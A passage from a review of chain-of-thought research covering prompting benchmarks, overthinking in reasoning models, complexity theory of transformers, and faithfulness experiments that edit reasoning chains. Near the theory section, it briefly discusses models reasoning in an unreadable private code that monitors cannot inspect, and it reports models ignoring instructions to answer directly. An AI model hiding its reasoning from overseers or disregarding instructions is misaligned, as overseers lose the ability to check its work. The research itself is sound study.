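The table probably understates the gain in mathematics because the mathematical group includes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Every model scored between 18% and 28% on GPQA with either prompt, and guessing would give 25%. A fault in the prompts or the scoring seems more likely than a test that is equally hard for GPT-4o and Llama 2 7B. Without GPQA, the mathematical averages are about 22% for direct answers and 59% with step-by-step reasoning. The largest gain on GSM8K was Qwen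 2 7B's, from 20.7% to 87.9%.

On CommonsenseQA, nine of the 14 models scored lower with step-by-step prompting, four scored higher and one scored the same. This agrees with the flat or falling commonsense scores from 2022.

Across the commonsense, knowledge and soft-reasoning groups, 59 of the 182 model-dataset pairs showed a statistically significant gain. Twenty-six of these came from MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, and its harder successor, MMLU Pro. Ten models gained significantly on StrategyQA, but its baseline again looks unreliable. Llama 2 7B rose from 31.2% to 39.5% on these true-or-false questions, and both scores are well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

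The wording of the trigger phrase hardly mattered. Sprague and colleagues tested four published prompts, including the "deep breath" phrase from OPRO, on seven datasets with Llama 3.1 8B, and none was consistently best. Adding worked examples also made little difference, with one notable exception.

The exception was a set of puzzles about assigning people to teams. With only an instruction to write steps, Llama 3.1 70B scored 65.2%, slightly below its 66.8% for direct answers. With a worked example in each prompt, it scored 89.2% with steps and 63.6% without. Sprague and colleagues think the example made a complicated final step clearer. Written steps may therefore still help on a task where the instruction alone doesn't raise the score, because the model may be writing the wrong steps.

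### Questions with an equals sign

Step-by-step prompting raised MMLU scores by a few points for most models. To predict which questions benefited, Sprague and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in the questions and in the models' reasoning. Checking only whether the question or the written reasoning contained an equals sign worked as well as the whole classifier.

Step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU by 4.2 points. Questions with an equals sign made up 10.3% of the total but accounted for 2.4 points of the gain. Dividing each part of the gain by its share of the questions gives an improvement of about 23 points on questions with an equals sign and 2 points on the rest.

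According to the paper's abstract, accuracy is almost identical with and without written steps unless a question involves an equals sign, and the introduction attributes "as much as 95%" of the MMLU gain to such questions. That figure is not typical, since the share was below 62% for half the models and ranged from 9.8% for Llama 2 7B to 100% for Qwen 2 7B. Llama 3.1 70B came closest to it, at 94%, but its total gain was only 1.9 points. The pattern is much clearer on MMLU Pro, where about two-fifths of the questions involve an equals sign and these questions accounted for at least 79% of the gain for 13 of the 14 models.

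The equals sign also identifies questions that involve calculation better than subject labels do. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 44.0% to 67.8% on MMLU Pro's business questions, many of which involve calculations about money. But a user can't use this test to decide in advance whether to ask for steps, because it partly relies on the reasoning the model has written. The user can still consider whether the question needs a calculation.

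### Planning a solution and carrying it out

Written steps could help a model plan a solution or carry it out. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney counts 48 people at an event, and Kelly thinks this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to find the number that gives 48 when multiplied by 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40.

To separate the two, Sprague and colleagues had models write a formal plan, in the form of a Python program for mathematics or a set of logical formulas for logic problems. They then compared three ways of getting an answer from it:

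1. The model answers immediately after writing the plan.
2. The model works through the plan step by step.
3. An outside program carries out the plan, using a Python interpreter for mathematics and an automated theorem prover for logic.

For many models and datasets, having a plan and answering immediately gave only a small part of chain of thought's gain over a direct answer. Working through the plan gave most of the gain, especially on problems with a lot of calculation. Handing the plan to an outside program did even better in most cases, and Sprague and colleagues describe chain of thought as "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such a program.

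Their scores on GSM8K-Hard fit this explanation. That dataset replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with larger ones, so the plan stays the same but the arithmetic gets harder. With written steps, GPT-4o's score fell from 95.8% on the original problems to 60.3% on the hard version, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 96.1% to 50.8%. Harder arithmetic may not account for the whole drop, because the models could have seen some of the original problems and answers in training.

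Some models often wrote plans that the outside program couldn't run, which counted as wrong answers in mathematics and as random guesses in logic. Most commonsense questions also have no agreed formal version to give the program.

Newer models also do better with an outside program on long exact problems. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested 12 models, including DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude Opus 4.5, on puzzles that involve putting a row of items into a target order by swapping neighbours. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved between 17% and 42% by writing steps, and between 76% and 94% when they could call a solver. The solver found the full sequence of swaps, so the model only had to pass on the puzzle and copy out the answer. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect tools would help less.

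GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 swaps, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. A constant error rate of 2% per step would leave about 55% of 30-step solutions intact, well above the actual 34%. Guo and colleagues therefore propose that the error rate rises as the chain gets longer. With the values they fitted to GPT-4o, the chance of getting m steps right is at most

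exp(−0.02 × m − 0.001 × m(m + 1)/2)

This gives about 77% for 10 steps and 34% for 30. They chose the formula's constants to fit these same results, so the close match is not independent evidence for it, but a statistical test did reject a constant error rate. They attribute the rising error rate to the model's attention to earlier states weakening as the text grows. Their evidence is a correlation between two quantities that both change with the depth of the puzzle.

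### Worked examples and larger problems

If worked examples teach a model a general procedure, the model should be able to apply it to larger problems than those in the prompt. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested this with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle. They varied how general the advice in the examples was and how many blocks the new problem had.

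Worked examples helped substantially only when they were very specific to the kind of problem being tested, such as building a single stack. Even then, accuracy dropped quickly once the stacks were taller than in the examples. A person who understood the procedure for four blocks could follow it for ten, though more slowly. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the models were matching the pattern of the examples and had not learned the procedure.

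That conclusion goes slightly further than the evidence. A model that follows the right procedure but makes occasional errors will also do worse on longer problems, as GPT-4o did with the swaps. The narrowness of the useful examples is better evidence for pattern matching, since occasional errors alone wouldn't explain why more general advice helped so little. Either way, success on small examples doesn't reliably predict success on large problems.

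### Models that no longer answer directly

Many models now write out steps unless the prompt forbids it, so the forced direct answers used as a baseline in pooled comparisons have become artificial. Comparing against them can make a phrase such as "think step by step" look much more helpful than a user would find it.

When Sprague and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to answer GSM8K questions immediately, it scored 18.5%. Writing out steps raised this to 85.4%, a gain of 67 points. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the same model only the question, with no instructions on how to answer, and it scored 67.3%. Starting its reply with "Let's think step by step" raised this to 81.4%, a gain of 14 points. The two teams' prompts also differed in other ways, but most of the difference between the two gains comes from the baseline.

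Pushkin and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mathstral-7B, which Mistral trained for mathematics. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent. The last two columns show the best result from prompts with 1 to 16 worked examples.

| Model | Question only | With the phrase | Human-written examples | Model's own solutions as examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
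| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

Starting the reply with "Let's think step by step" added only 2.3 points for Mathstral and Qwen, far less than the gains of 2022. Llama gained more because it didn't always write its reasoning first, and the phrase stops it from opening with a number. When asked how much water is in a mixture of orange and pineapple drinks after a litre of the orange drink has spilled, Llama opened with "16 liters", correctly worked out 15 a few sentences later, then kept calculating and went back to 16.

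Human-written examples lowered Mathstral's accuracy by almost 10 points. Pushkin and colleagues think that copying an unfamiliar style and format distracts the model from the problem. Examples taken from the model's own solutions did little or no harm, which supports this explanation. But the experiment doesn't rule out that human-written solutions lead the model to write shorter or less careful working. The paper's text exaggerates the harm to Qwen. It gives 83.4% as the highest accuracy with human-written examples, but the paper's table includes 87.6%, only one point below the score with no examples.

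How the researchers extracted answers mattered even more. With one human-written example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer after four hash marks, the format used in GSM8K's solutions. The same written solutions scored 86.9% when a second prompt asked Qwen to state its final number. With 16 examples, the first method gave 81.1%, mostly because the extra examples taught Qwen where to put the hash marks, though the gain could look like improved reasoning.

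The paper appeared in August 2026, but the three models it tested date from 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters. It predicts that free-form answers will outperform answers prompted with the phrase as models improve. The results don't yet show this, because the phrase still helped all three models.

### Averages and reliability

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, compared three prompts on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. One prompt told the model to answer without any explanation or thinking, one said "Think step by step", and the third added no instruction. They asked each question 25 times with each prompt, so they could measure consistency as well as average accuracy.

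Among five models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy over the direct prompt by 13.5% (probably percentage points) for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest gain, 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, was not statistically significant. These gains are further reason to doubt the chance-level GPQA scores in the 2024 tests, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 26% with or without steps.

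When a model had to answer a question correctly all 25 times to get credit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still improved, by 10.1%, and GPT-4o showed no significant change. The other three models got significantly worse, with Gemini 1.5 Pro falling by 17.2%.

Average accuracy can rise while consistency falls because the two measures depend on different questions. Suppose a model always gets an easy question right when it answers directly, but makes a mistake 3% of the time when it writes steps. Its chance of getting all 25 attempts right falls from 100% to 0.97²⁵, or about 47%. On a hard question, steps might raise its success rate from 20% to 60%. That raises the average far more than the easy question lowers it, but the model will still almost never get all 25 attempts right. The average matters more to someone who asks a question once, while someone who runs the same routine task thousands of times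 may care more about the new mistakes on easy questions.

Requests with the step-by-step prompt also took 35% to 600% longer than those with the direct one, adding 5 to 15 seconds each. Many of the models wrote some reasoning even without an instruction, so the gains over prompts that force a direct answer again overstate the effect of adding the step-by-step instruction.

The phrase changed reasoning models' average accuracy only slightly, raising it by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini and lowering it by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of questions Gemini got right every time also fell by 13.1%. Requests took 20% to 80% longer, or about 10 to 20 seconds. Meincke and colleagues concluded that such small gains rarely justify the delay. In 2025, OpenAI similarly advised developers not to ask its reasoning models for step-by-step thinking, because the models already reason before they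 answer.

### Tasks where deliberation does harm

Writing out steps mostly made no difference on commonsense questions, and it makes models clearly worse on a few kinds of task. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for such tasks in psychology, where it has long been known that thinking aloud can lower people's performance. They found large drops in model performance in three areas, each with its own likely cause.

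In the first task, the model sees strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules and must judge whether new strings follow them. People often learn to do this by feel and do worse when they try to put the rules into words. A model that writes steps has the same difficulty, because it tends to state a simple rule that doesn't capture the pattern and then apply it. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before answering, scored 36.3 points lower than GPT-4o on this task. Some of the gap may come from other differences between the models, but GPT-4o also did worse when it wrote steps.

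In another task, the model must find a photograph of the same person among several similar faces. Words are too coarse for this, since a description such as "brown hair and a narrow face" may fit every photograph. A model that relies on such a description loses detail from the image.

The last task is to learn labels for a set of objects when most labels follow a rule but some are exceptions. Explaining each label encourages people to look for a general rule, and the same happened with models. The models kept applying the rule to the exceptions and took many more rounds to learn the full set, which they could have memorised.

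The comparison with people is only a rough guide, because Liu and colleagues also tested three tasks on which deliberation harms people but written steps did not harm the models. One likely reason is that people and models have different limits. For example, a person may forget earlier details while talking through a decision, but a model still has them in its input. To predict whether written steps will hurt a model on a given task, it helps to ask why thinking aloud hurts people on it and whether the same reason applies to the model.

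### Reasoning that runs too long

Even on mathematics, longer reasoning can reduce accuracy. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several studies in which accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning, then falls. Wrong answers also tend to follow longer chains than right ones.

Problem difficulty could explain the second finding. Harder problems lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so long chains would be associated with wrong answers even if their length did no harm. A fair test has to vary the length of the reasoning on the same problem.

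Guo and colleagues came close to such a test with their swapping puzzles. Their results only weakly support their claim that extended reasoning causes the failures they observed. Prompts that encouraged longer reasoning raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.2 points. Telling the model how many swaps the shortest solution needed raised it by 3.6 to 6.9 points, and training Llama 3.1 8B on solutions of the ideal length raised it by 0.9. The models failed mainly because the puzzles needed many exact steps, and making the reasoning longer or closer to the ideal length made little difference.

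There is stronger evidence that reasoning models waste effort. Hu and colleagues describe studies in which these models wrote tens or even hundreds of times as much as ordinary models on trivial problems, with almost no gain in accuracy. Some models reach the right answer, then keep checking it or replace it with another. Questions with missing information can cause even more waste. A model may point out the gap early in its reasoning, then fill the rest with guesses about what the user meant.

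On some hard problems, models instead switch between approaches without following a promising one far enough. One study in the survey found that models reason more as puzzles get harder, but only up to a point, after which they reason less even with plenty of tokens left. A fixed limit on length would therefore save tokens on easy questions but would not help with hard ones where the model stops too early.

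Asking for less reasoning doesn't always work either. Hu and colleagues report cases of models ignoring an instruction to answer directly, or setting aside a correct answer the researchers had given them and starting to reason again. Getting a true direct-answer baseline from such a model therefore requires checking that it answers before it reasons.

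## Mathematical results on what intermediate text adds

Written steps help most in mathematics and logic, where each result often depends on earlier ones. One explanation is that a transformer can perform only a limited number of sequential operations before producing each token. Another is that the facts a question connects may rarely appear together in the model's training data. Researchers have proved theorems about both explanations, but the theorems cover less than people sometimes claim.

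### Eight pointers, with and without written steps

Each layer of a transformer can do many operations in parallel because it processes every input token at once. An operation that needs the result of another usually has to happen in a later layer, and the number of layers is fixed, however long the prompt is.

Suppose a prompt lists nine boxes, each containing the number of another box, and asks which box you reach if you start at box 3 and follow the numbers for eight steps. As a simplification, suppose also that each layer of a four-layer model can do one lookup.

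| Lookup | Box | Number inside | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | Layer 1 | Run 1 writes 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | Layer 2 | Run 2 writes 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | Layer 3 | Run 3 writes 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | Layer 4 | Run 4 writes 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | No layers left | Run 5 writes 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 9 | No layers left | Run 6 writes 9 |
| 7 | 9 | 5 | No layers left | Run 7 writes 5 |
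| 8 | 5 | 8 | No layers left | Run 8 writes 8 |

When the model answers directly, it has only reached the number 6 when it runs out of layers. If it writes each number down, each run needs only one lookup, because the previous number is already in the input. Each written number goes back in at the bottom layer, so the model can use all its layers again. With L layers and T written tokens, information can pass through up to L × T layers in sequence, which is 32 in this example.

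A network could use fewer layers by doubling the number of pointers it follows at each layer. If every position could read every other, layer 1 could compute where two pointers lead from each box, layer 2 where four lead, and layer 3 where eight lead. A proof that a problem needs written steps has to rule out every such shortcut.

### Problems that one run can't solve

To study what intermediate text adds, researchers compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A quantity is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

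| Class | Problems in the class |
|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Those that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve, with any number of inputs to a gate |
| TC⁰ | The same, but the circuits may also use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1 |
| NC¹ | Those that polynomial-size circuits can solve with two inputs per gate and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length |
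| L | Those that a computer can solve with working memory that grows with the logarithm of the input length |
| P | Those that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal had shown earlier that a transformer answering directly can solve only problems in TC⁰, assuming it has a fixed number of layers and uses numbers whose length in bits grows with the logarithm of the input length.

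Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, applied this limit to two school tasks: evaluating an expression with brackets and solving a set of linear equations. They did all arithmetic modulo a prime, so each number fits in one token. They showed both tasks are at least as hard as any problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, for any fixed depth and any polynomial limit on width, there is a size at which no such transformer can answer the problem directly. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

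A small transformer of constant size can evaluate expressions and solve equations if it writes out the steps. Feng and colleagues constructed one with five layers for expressions and another with four for equations. To evaluate an expression, the model does one operation per step and copies the rest. Modulo 11, for example, 7 × (5 + 4) becomes 7 × 9 and then 8, because 63 leaves a remainder of 8. The theorem doesn't cover multiplying long numbers, which is a separate difficulty.

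They also trained transformers on these tasks and on two others from algorithms textbooks. Models that answered directly were mostly less than 60% accurate. Models trained on worked solutions learned all four tasks and did well on inputs longer than those they had seen in training.

### How power grows with the number of steps

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how much a transformer gains from a given number of steps. If n is the length of the input and t(n) the number of written steps, their main result is

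TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

Here CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve in t(n) steps. TIME is the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in that many steps, and SPACE is the set it can solve with that much memory. The symbol ⊆ means that every problem in the left-hand set is also in the right-hand one.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
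|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| About log n | Nothing outside L |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, and some harder problems |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

A finite-state machine reads its input once and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. The Coin Flip task, for example, needs only two states, heads and tails. A transformer can simulate such a machine by writing the new state after each input token. To simulate a Turing machine, it writes each change to the machine's memory, and it reads a memory location by looking up the latest change made there.

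These constructions depend on an unusual form of attention, the part of a layer that combines information from different tokens. It must give equal weight to every token it selects and none to the rest. The network also needs a slightly modified way of rescaling its internal numbers. The limits on what transformers can solve hold with or without these changes.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) assume that every number has a fixed number of bits and that the model rounds after each addition. Under these assumptions, a transformer that answers directly can solve only problems in AC⁰, which excludes deciding whether a long list contains an odd number of ones. With T written steps, a transformer can carry out any circuit of T gates by writing the value of one gate at a time. Li and colleagues allow a different transformer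 for each input length, while Merrill and Sabharwal use a single one for all lengths.

They also proved that these transformers cannot go beyond AC⁰ with only about log n steps. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is about 10 steps. If each step is a 0 or a 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains, and a fixed-depth circuit can check them all in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise found no specific problem that a logarithmic number of steps would help with.

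In one experiment, small transformers had to combine a long list of shuffles of five objects, a problem that needs written steps if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Without steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing, but models that wrote the result of each shuffle solved the task even with few layers. Control models were trained to predict the same intermediate results but couldn't write them down and read them back. They did worse than the models that wrote steps, so the extra training information can't explain the whole gain.

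### A limit that needs no conjecture

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit on direct answers without assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Their task resembles the box problem, but each lookup uses a different list and an extra number given at the end of the prompt. Most current language models process each token without seeing later ones, so they can't combine these lookups in advance. For L lookups, a model with L layers fails if

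H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where H is the number of attention heads (the parts of a layer that read from other tokens), d is the size of each head and p is the number of bits per number. A small model with one more layer can do the task, as can a single layer that writes L steps.

The formula applies only to inputs far longer than any used in practice. For example, a one-layer model with 32 heads of size 128 and 16-bit numbers has H × d × p = 65,536. The theorem rules out this model only when n is at least 65,536¹⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ tokens, and extra layers raise this number much higher. The proof establishes a difference between answering directly and writing steps, but it doesn't show whether a particular model will fail to follow eight pointers.

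### How many steps a task needs

Few lower bounds are known for how long a chain must be to make a task possible, according to *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026). *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) gives one for a single layer applying a long series of functions, each to the result of the last. The number of steps must grow at least as fast as √(n / (H × d × p)), so quadrupling n doubles this minimum.

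*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves lower bounds on the number of reasoning steps that models with several layers need, assuming that each attention head reads only the position with the highest score. The number of steps must grow at least in proportion to the input length for three tasks: deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones, finding a middle digit of a product, and finding the median of a list. For deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, it must grow at least in proportion to the number of connections multiplied by the logarithm of the number of points.

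A model whose chain is too short can't determine whether the input contains an odd number of ones. The proof shows that, with such a chain, one can fix part of the input so that every attention head attends to that part, and the answer no longer depends on the remaining bits. But changing any one of those bits changes the correct answer. A row of dots helps very little, because the number of dots needed grows faster than any polynomial in the input length.

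Real attention can combine information from many positions, and some idealised transformers can count 1s directly, so the bounds don't determine how long a real model's chain must be. They also apply to the worst input of each length, not the average one. Still, trained models' behaviour is broadly consistent with the bounds. On strings of up to 500 bits, small transformers still succeeded when Amiri and colleagues kept only every third step, but not when many more steps were removed.

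Counting ones also shows why a problem can be solvable in theory but hard to learn. It belongs to TC⁰, yet transformers struggle to learn it on long inputs without written steps. Amiri and colleagues attribute this to the answer's sensitivity to every bit. Without written steps, the weights that solve the task must be very precise, so training seldom finds them. If the model writes the running result, much less precise weights are enough.

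### Average accuracy without the chain

A model can be 99% accurate even if a theorem proves that it must fail on some input, so *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies average accuracy. It defines a task's ceiling as the highest accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can reach on typical inputs. If a model's chain of thought is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, accuracy can't stay above the ceiling for long inputs, regardless of how the model was trained.

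Their main test resembles the shuffling task, with 60 possible rearrangements of five objects. Its ceiling is the guessing rate of 1 in 60. This presumably also assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, since an unconditional proof would settle whether they do. Small transformers that wrote the running result were always right on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements, but their accuracy fell to the guessing rate when the researchers erased the chain. Models trained without chains did well on short lists, and those with more layers handled longer lists before their accuracy collapsed.

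This is stronger evidence that models use their steps than a theorem about what some weights could do, but it requires a task with a low ceiling, and nobody knows the ceiling of ordinary mathematics benchmarks. On a problem that one run can solve, a model may write correct steps and ignore them, like the model in the earlier example that recalls the answer to the apple problem.

The theorem also doesn't require the chain to be readable. A model could do the box problem in a private code, with "cat" for 7 and "lamp" for 4, and gain just as much serial computation. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated upper limits on how much serial computation Google's Gemma 3 models can do without interpretable intermediate steps. A low limit means long serial reasoning has to pass through the written text, where a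 person or program can look for it.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) acknowledges that tokens can carry reasoning even when the text is neither legible nor faithful. It considers counting only fairly grammatical text as interpretable, but warns that developers might then train models to write clean English. That could make the text less faithful or hide a loss of faithfulness.

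### Steps that connect separate facts

*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) explains the benefit of intermediate text by which facts appear together in the training data, not by the number of layers in the model. For example, pages about France name its capital, and pages about Paris describe its climate, but few pages connect France directly with the climate of its capital. A model asked "What is the climate of France's capital?" can use two connections it has seen many times if it first writes "Paris".

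In probabilities, if A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A)

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. Suppose that B is true 90% of the time when A is true, and that C is true 80% of the time when B is true and 10% when it is false. The chance of C given A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 73%. A model that has never seen A and C together can't estimate this directly, but it can if it goes through B.

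Prystawski and colleagues proved that intermediate steps reduce the average error in a simple case. In this case, the variables form a single chain, the training data contains only neighbouring pairs, and the model minimises a measure of error that pulls its estimates towards equal probabilities. When the model directly estimates a pair it has never seen, it therefore gives each outcome equal probability, which is 50% in the example. Going through the variables in between gives an estimate closer to the true value.

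"Why Think Step by Step? Reasoning Emerges from the Locality of Experience" tested small 10-layer transformers trained on artificial data about 100 linked variables. Each training sample showed a group of closely linked variables, and some pairs never appeared together. For these pairs, the model estimated one variable from the other much more accurately when it wrote intermediate variables first. The intermediate variables it chose worked about as well as the ideal ones, but irrelevant ones didn't help.

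Writing steps didn't help substantially when samples contained nearly all the variables, or when the groups didn't match the real links. For pairs that had appeared together in training, direct estimates were almost perfect. Learning to answer directly from complete data took more than three times as much training as learning from local groups and writing steps.

This is good evidence that local data can make steps useful, but the researchers designed the test to favour the effect. They chose networks with strong links between distant variables, because a model can do well without learning weak ones. Nobody has shown how much of the benefit in large language models comes from local data.

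### Where the theory fits the experiments

Both explanations predict that steps help when an answer depends on intermediate results and do little when the model can recall the answer directly. This fits the finding that gains are concentrated in mathematics and logic. The serial explanation also fits Sprague and colleagues' finding that working through a plan gave most of the benefit. The locality explanation fits Wang and Zhou's results on celebrities' birth years, since a biography usually includes the year but seldom includes whether it is even.

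The depth theorems don't fully explain the original gains on GSM8K. Its problems take two to eight basic operations, while large models have dozens of layers, so depth alone may not prevent a direct answer. More likely, training hadn't taught the models to combine the operations in one pass through their layers. The two causes may be related, because a calculation that needs many layers is probably also harder to learn.

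The theorems also don't explain why small models gained so little. The construction by Feng and colleagues needs only five layers, yet PaLM's 8-billion-parameter version did slightly worse on GSM8K when it wrote out steps. The construction shows that suitable weights exist for one task, but Merrill and Sabharwal caution that training may not find them. The impossibility results don't depend on training, because they apply to all possible weights.

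The theory also does not explain why "Let's think step by step" scored 33 points higher than "The answer is after the proof." Feng and colleagues chose not to address how a prompt gets a model to write steps.

In theory, extra steps can't reduce what a transformer with the best possible weights can solve, but real models sometimes do worse when they reason for longer. The constructions assume that every step is correct. In Guo and colleagues' swapping puzzles, GPT-4o failed more often as the solutions got longer, even though it could write out every step.

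## Experiments that alter the written reasoning

For most questions, nobody can prove that a model needed its written steps, so researchers change the steps to test whether the model used them. If the answer depends on the steps, it should change too.

Suppose a program edits the chain for the cafeteria problem so that 23 − 20 = 3 becomes 23 − 20 = 4, and the model continues from there. If it answers 10, it used the written number. If it still answers 9, it may have ignored the step, or it may have noticed the mistake and gone back to the question. If A(x, z) is the answer the model gives to question x after chain z, and z′ is the edited chain, the experiment counts how often

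A(x, z′) ≠ A(x, z)

The question stays in the input both times, so the model always has another source of information besides the chain.

### Four edits to one model's reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a 175-billion-parameter model at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. They sampled 100 chains for each question from eight multiple-choice tests. The chains averaged four sentences. The team made four kinds of edit:

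1. Cut the chain short after each sentence in turn and ask for the answer. If the answer is already settled, the missing sentences didn't determine it.
2. Have another model put a mistake into one sentence, then let the tested model write the rest of the chain and answer.
3. Have another model reword the start of the chain without seeing the question. This removes any information hidden in the choice of words.
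4. Replace the whole chain with dots, to test whether the extra computation helps by itself.

The table shows the model's accuracy and roughly how often the first two edits changed its answer, averaged over the position of the edit.

| Test | Changed after cutting (%) | Changed after a mistake (%) | Accuracy, direct (%) | Accuracy, with steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44 | 52 | 28 | 43 |
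| LogiQA (logic) | 26 | 31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 12 | 21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 12 | 23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 11 | 20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 7 | 15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 5 | 11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2 | 7 | 96 | 96 |

In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. After the edit changed 24% to 20%, the model used the altered number and calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, then chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the nearest option, although 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%.

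Written reasoning can influence a model's answer without making it much more accurate. On LogiQA, writing out the steps raised accuracy by only one point, but editing those steps changed the answer more often than on any other test except AQuA.

Rewording the chains left accuracy almost unchanged on nearly every test, so their phrasing probably didn't carry hidden information that the model used. Dots didn't raise accuracy at any length up to that of the longest chain, and they slightly lowered it on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA. The result with dots is better evidence than Wei and colleagues' test, which used far fewer of them.

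### Larger models and easier questions

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a measure that needed less compute: how often a model's answer after step-by-step reasoning differed from its direct answer. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, answers changed less often as the models got larger and as the sums got easier. They suggested that a smaller model may be the better choice when faithful reasoning matters.

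However, high accuracy limits how often answers can change. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time with or without steps, so both answers must have been right, and therefore the same, at least 92% of the time, even if the model used its written steps on every question. But this limit doesn't explain all the low scores. By the same calculation, up to 22% of answers could have changed on ARC Challenge, but fewer than 10% did.

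In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the comparison on three families of open models. Larger Llama 2 models again kept their direct answers more often. Some small Pythia models also kept theirs often, but mainly because they favoured certain letters regardless of the question. To correct for this, the team divided each model's score by how often it chose the same letter when the options were reordered.

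The corrected score followed accuracy closely, with an R² of 0.74 (1 would be a perfect linear fit), compared with 0.025 before the correction. Bentham and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt the measure, but the correction probably creates much of the link. An accurate model has to change letter when the right answer moves, so with four options it repeats its letter only about a quarter of the time. The correction divides by that rate, which roughly quadruples the model's score. A model that always picks A repeats its letter every time, so its score stays the same.

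### Worked examples with invalid logic

*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) altered the worked examples that the model imitates, not the model's own steps. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42 and they eat 35, which leaves 39. The invalid version subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds the 35 they ate to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach 39.

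They gave these examples to text-davinci-002 and tested it on 800 GSM8K problems and 125 Bamboogle questions, which require combining facts. The Bamboogle score measures overlap with the right answer.

| Worked examples | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Bamboogle score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Valid steps | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid steps | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Steps in shuffled order | 23.1 | 33.8 |
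| Steps unrelated to the example's question | 11.0 | 23.9 |

Examples with invalid reasoning still worked surprisingly well. When the model reached the right answer, its steps were almost always valid, so it can't have copied its method from the examples. This supports the idea that prompts mostly bring out step-by-step solutions the model can already write. In *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023), invalid examples barely changed the accuracy of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

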